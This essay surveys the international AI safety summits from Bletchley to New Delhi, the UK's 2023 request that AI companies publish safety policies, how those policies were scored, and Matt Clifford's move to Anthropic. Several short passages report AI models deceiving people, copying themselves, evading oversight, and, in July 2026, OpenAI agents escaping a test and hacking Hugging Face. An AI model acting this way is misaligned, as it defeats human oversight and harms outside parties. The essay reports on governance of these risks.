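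This can be checked, at least roughly, against what countries signed afterwards.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Main text | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
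| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul summit produced two main texts: a leaders' declaration signed by ten countries and the EU, and a ministerial statement signed by a larger group the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministerial statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, are also not among its signatories, while Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories.

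In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers went well beyond Bletchley. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. A model might cross such a threshold, for example, if it could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission. The second example is close to the language about AI systems seeking influence that had dropped out of the Bletchley draft.

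So the more specific text had fewer of the signatures that made Bletchley notable. The evidence doesn't show whether China refused because of the detail. Researchers in Beijing had themselves brought up weapons and self-copying AI when Clifford's team visited. China may have objected to something else, such as the emphasis on safety institutes or signing alongside the other countries involved.

The pattern reversed in Paris, where China and India signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI but Britain and the United States did not. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories and reported that the two countries refused for very different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked the focus on multilateralism and the references to diversity and inclusion. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill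 a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government, by then under Labour, wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on national security, and denied that it was following the United States.

Britain said the Paris text, which it refused to sign, lacked practical clarity on global governance. That explanation is a little awkward, because the Bletchley Declaration offered hardly any either. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the Paris text the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility on safe AI. Britain did have grounds to object that the text omitted security, which had been central at Bletchley.

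The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations behind the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China, and three more countries joined later. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted that every G7 member endorsed the text, so both the United States and Britain had returned. But the subject had changed, and the declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", according to CEPA's *AI Summitry*. In a passage on "secure and trusted AI", quoted in The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026 emphasises international cooperation to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2026), the countries recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. Most of the rest concerns access to AI, economic growth and social good.

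Later hosts also dropped "safety" from the summit's name. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Clifford had hoped that words agreed in 2023 would make later talks with China easier. The United States and China both signed again in Delhi, but that text left out the Bletchley language about catastrophic harm, so there is little sign that the 2023 wording kept much of the original subject in later talks.

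In December 2026, Krasodomski argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control of AI, and that it would need the support of both the United States and China.

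## The request that AI companies publish their safety policies

In September 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The request served the summit's third objective, safety measures by individual organisations. The companies published their policies on 27 October, five days before the summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that responded: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the web page that collects the responses, also includes the start-up Inflection, which joined late.

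There is little evidence of what Clifford did to get the policies published. The press release credits Donelan and mentions neither Clifford nor Black. Google DeepMind (2023) also wrote that the request came from the Secretary of State. Clifford and Black began formal talks with companies that same month, so they may well have helped to prepare the request or pressed companies to answer it. But when the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Clifford what the summit had accomplished, he listed the declaration, the science report, the testing agreement and the two further summits, and did not mention the policies.

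### The nine areas

The government asked the companies about:

1. responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance which dangerous capabilities would make a company add safeguards, slow down or pause
2. model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would
3. reporting on models and sharing information with governments and users
4. security, including protection of the model weights
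5. a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. watermarks and other means of identifying AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
9. controls on training data, and audits of it

Many of the companies had already made promises on much of this in July 2023, from evaluations to risk research. Britain added capability scaling, misuse and training data. Google DeepMind recalled being asked about seven areas. Officials may have added misuse and training data to the request after September, since a companion paper, also called *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), describes these two as additional suggestions.

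The government's paper listed 42 practices that companies might adopt across the nine areas. The government called them a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination". It said that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable, and that the companies were best placed to decide which applied to them. The paper was a point of reference, and companies were not required to adopt any of the practices.

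### Deciding in advance when to stop

Capability scaling is the most important of the nine because it connects the others to a decision. A company can test a model thoroughly, find that it is dangerous and release it anyway. If the company has already said publicly what it would do in that case, outsiders can at least hold it to that commitment.

The UK government suggested that a company assess a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. The early assessment matters because even an unreleased model can cause harm, if someone steals it or if it goes wrong while staff are using it. The company would then set risk thresholds. It might decide not to release a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. It would define each threshold in terms of specific observations, precise enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether the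 model had crossed it. It would also decide which safeguards it needed at each threshold before going further.

If tests show that a new model has crossed the cyberattack threshold, the company tells the relevant government authorities and proposes safeguards. It then puts the safeguards in place, assesses the remaining risk, and informs the authorities again before release. It pauses training, or restricts access to a model that customers are already using, only if the agreed safeguards are not ready.

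The government also wanted companies to share details of their risk assessments with one another and to consider publishing summaries. A company's board might approve the policy, and named individuals might be responsible for the main decisions.

The paper acknowledged weaknesses in the approach. The science of evaluation was too new for tests to detect every risk reliably, so the government recommended setting some thresholds low, so that a company would act before it reached the worst risks. The paper also said that the authorities companies were supposed to inform might not exist yet. Each company would choose its own thresholds, so two companies could follow the procedure faithfully and make opposite decisions about similar models.

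### How the answers scored

Within days, 15 researchers led from Cambridge, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, had compared six of the companies' policies with the government's list of practices. They gave each company two points for every practice it clearly met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

| Company | Score | Capability scaling policy in October 2023 |
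|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI was working on a Risk-Informed Development Policy, and it avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* described a new team that would track persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and self-copying AI. But OpenAI had not made clear whether its policy would include thresholds set in advance, safeguards for each threshold and preparations to pause, which were the core of what the government was asking about. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was preparing its risk management for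 future models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but they gave half credit for a "maybe", so a company that earned "maybe" on all 42 would have scored 50% without clearly meeting any. They also gave every practice the same weight. Capability scaling accounts for only seven of the 42, so Microsoft could score 75% while pointing to another company's unfinished policy. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* argued that OpenAI's policies as a whole were clearly second best, and that grading one answer at a time underrated them.

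The researchers found that none of the six companies followed the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data, and none was prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six followed the practice of conducting safety research, which the researchers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely.

### Soares's objections

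Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that smarter-than-human AI could cause human extinction, reviewed the request and the companies' answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He thought most of the government's questions were fine but that some things were "glaringly missing", above all independent risk assessments. He wanted a panel of actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was, so that nobody would have to rely on the companies' own claims.

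He also rejected the premise of capability scaling. He thought there was "no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", though it was good for companies to start writing down when they would pause. He wanted to reverse the default, so that developers would stay where they were unless they could show a real need to go further. He also asked what would happen if a leading company stopped and smaller groups were not far behind it. The companion paper does not answer this. It describes how one company should pause, which does little to prevent several others from reaching a capability they are already close to.

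Soares judged that none of the policies was close to adequate. He put Anthropic first, OpenAI close behind and Meta last. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. Gray also persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft, arguing that DeepMind had at least mentioned bioweapons, while Microsoft never brought up catastrophic risks. He doubted that readers could learn much from such documents. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 to people who found flaws in its systems and another up to $20,000, and he couldn't see what to conclude from that.

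Much of this depends on Soares's belief that current methods cannot produce a safe superhuman AI, but someone who thinks the risks are modest could still accept his case for independent assessment. They would also have reason to want an outsider to check whether a company follows its own policy, and the companion paper recommended external verification.

### From a request to a legal duty

OpenAI published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, about seven weeks after the other answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. The framework set out the thresholds the government had asked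 about in the autumn.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) says the framework broadly followed "the approach of responsible capability scaling", the British government's term.

The same month, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government, the signatories were the seven companies on the Bletchley page and nine others, including the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, a country with no companies on Donelan's list.

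By November 2025 many of the leading companies had published safety policies as promised, but it was harder to tell whether they were following them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all signed the commitments and published frameworks. Based on the companies' own survey answers, it judged that two of the five had substantially implemented their frameworks. It could not establish how much another two had implemented.

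Companies have also kept rewriting their policies. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, adding measures against models that might deceive people into giving up control. The company revised it again that September and in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, found it better overall but criticised its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's internal judgement. Because the system is voluntary, nobody can stop a company from weakening its own thresholds.

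Legislators have since limited that freedom somewhat. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI has written a Frontier Governance Framework to address the requirements of both laws. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight.

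Britain still relies on voluntary commitments. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### How much the request changed

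Most of the substance of the companies' safety policies existed before Donelan asked the companies to publish them. OpenAI (2023) presented its response as progress on the promises of July 2023. Anthropic already had its scaling policy, and the government said that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action.

The request added a common set of headings and a date. Because the companies answered the same questions on the same day, outsiders could compare them almost at once and see that only one of the six had a published scaling policy. Later summits seem to have worked as deadlines too. Google DeepMind published its first framework in the month of the Seoul summit and its first revision in the week before the Paris summit. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit, reported the company's progress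 on what it had promised at Bletchley and Seoul.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both preparing policies by October 2023, so the summits probably only made these appear sooner. Outside pressure may have mattered more for Meta, which had the lowest score in 2023 and had published a framework by 2025, but Britain's request was only one of several sources of that pressure.

### The charge of regulatory capture

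Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Some commentators saw the beginnings of this at Bletchley. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, raised a version of this concern with Clifford at the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She said that if regulators demanded expensive safety checks, only big developers could afford them.

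Clifford agreed that this was a "huge risk" and said it was the reason for concentrating on the companies that build the models. A small firm builds on a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic rather than spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train its own, and it needs to know that the developer has made the model safe. He accepted that some criticisms of the relationship between government and big companies were reasonable, but denied that the summit was a case of capture. "If you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny," he told the MPs.

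This is a good answer to Fletcher, since the request put no burden on small firms, but a weaker one to people who feared that the government was being too gentle with large firms. The companies wrote their own responses, decided which of the 42 practices applied to them and faced no penalty for leaving things out. The testing agreement was also voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for British testing. Scrutiny that a company can decline is better than none, but it is not very unusual.

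None of this proves regulatory capture. No AI law was in force, so the government could not have forced the companies to publish anything, and a request was one of the few options it had.

### Clifford's move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies that had answered the 2023 request, announced that Clifford was joining as managing director of international affairs to lead its work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

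He planned to keep chairing ARIA, the public research agency. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported Anthropic's assurance that he would recuse himself from any matters involving the company. But on 4 September Onwurah wrote to the AI minister that there was a "clear conflict of interest", because ARIA puts public money into research that is often related to AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

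Two days later Clifford decided to resign. He wrote that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Guardian, pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to go. Both accounts can be true, since he could have given in to criticism without anyone asking him to go.

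The science minister, Chris McDonald, told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that might benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). The government had therefore considered the conflict before the announcement and thought it manageable. McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of the safeguards. McDonald was confident in these arrangements but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts of interest.

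Darling (2026) argued in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now have to compete with a lobbyist who knew every senior politician and official who mattered. Clifford had gained that access, he said, because he was supposed to champion those start-ups. He pointed out that Sunak had also joined Anthropic as an adviser.

These objections concern ARIA and Clifford's influence in 2026. Onwurah does not accuse him in the letter of favouring Anthropic at Bletchley. The summit had ended almost three years earlier, and there is no evidence that the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected his work on it. Outsiders ranked Anthropic's 2023 policy first, but Clifford had no part in the ranking.
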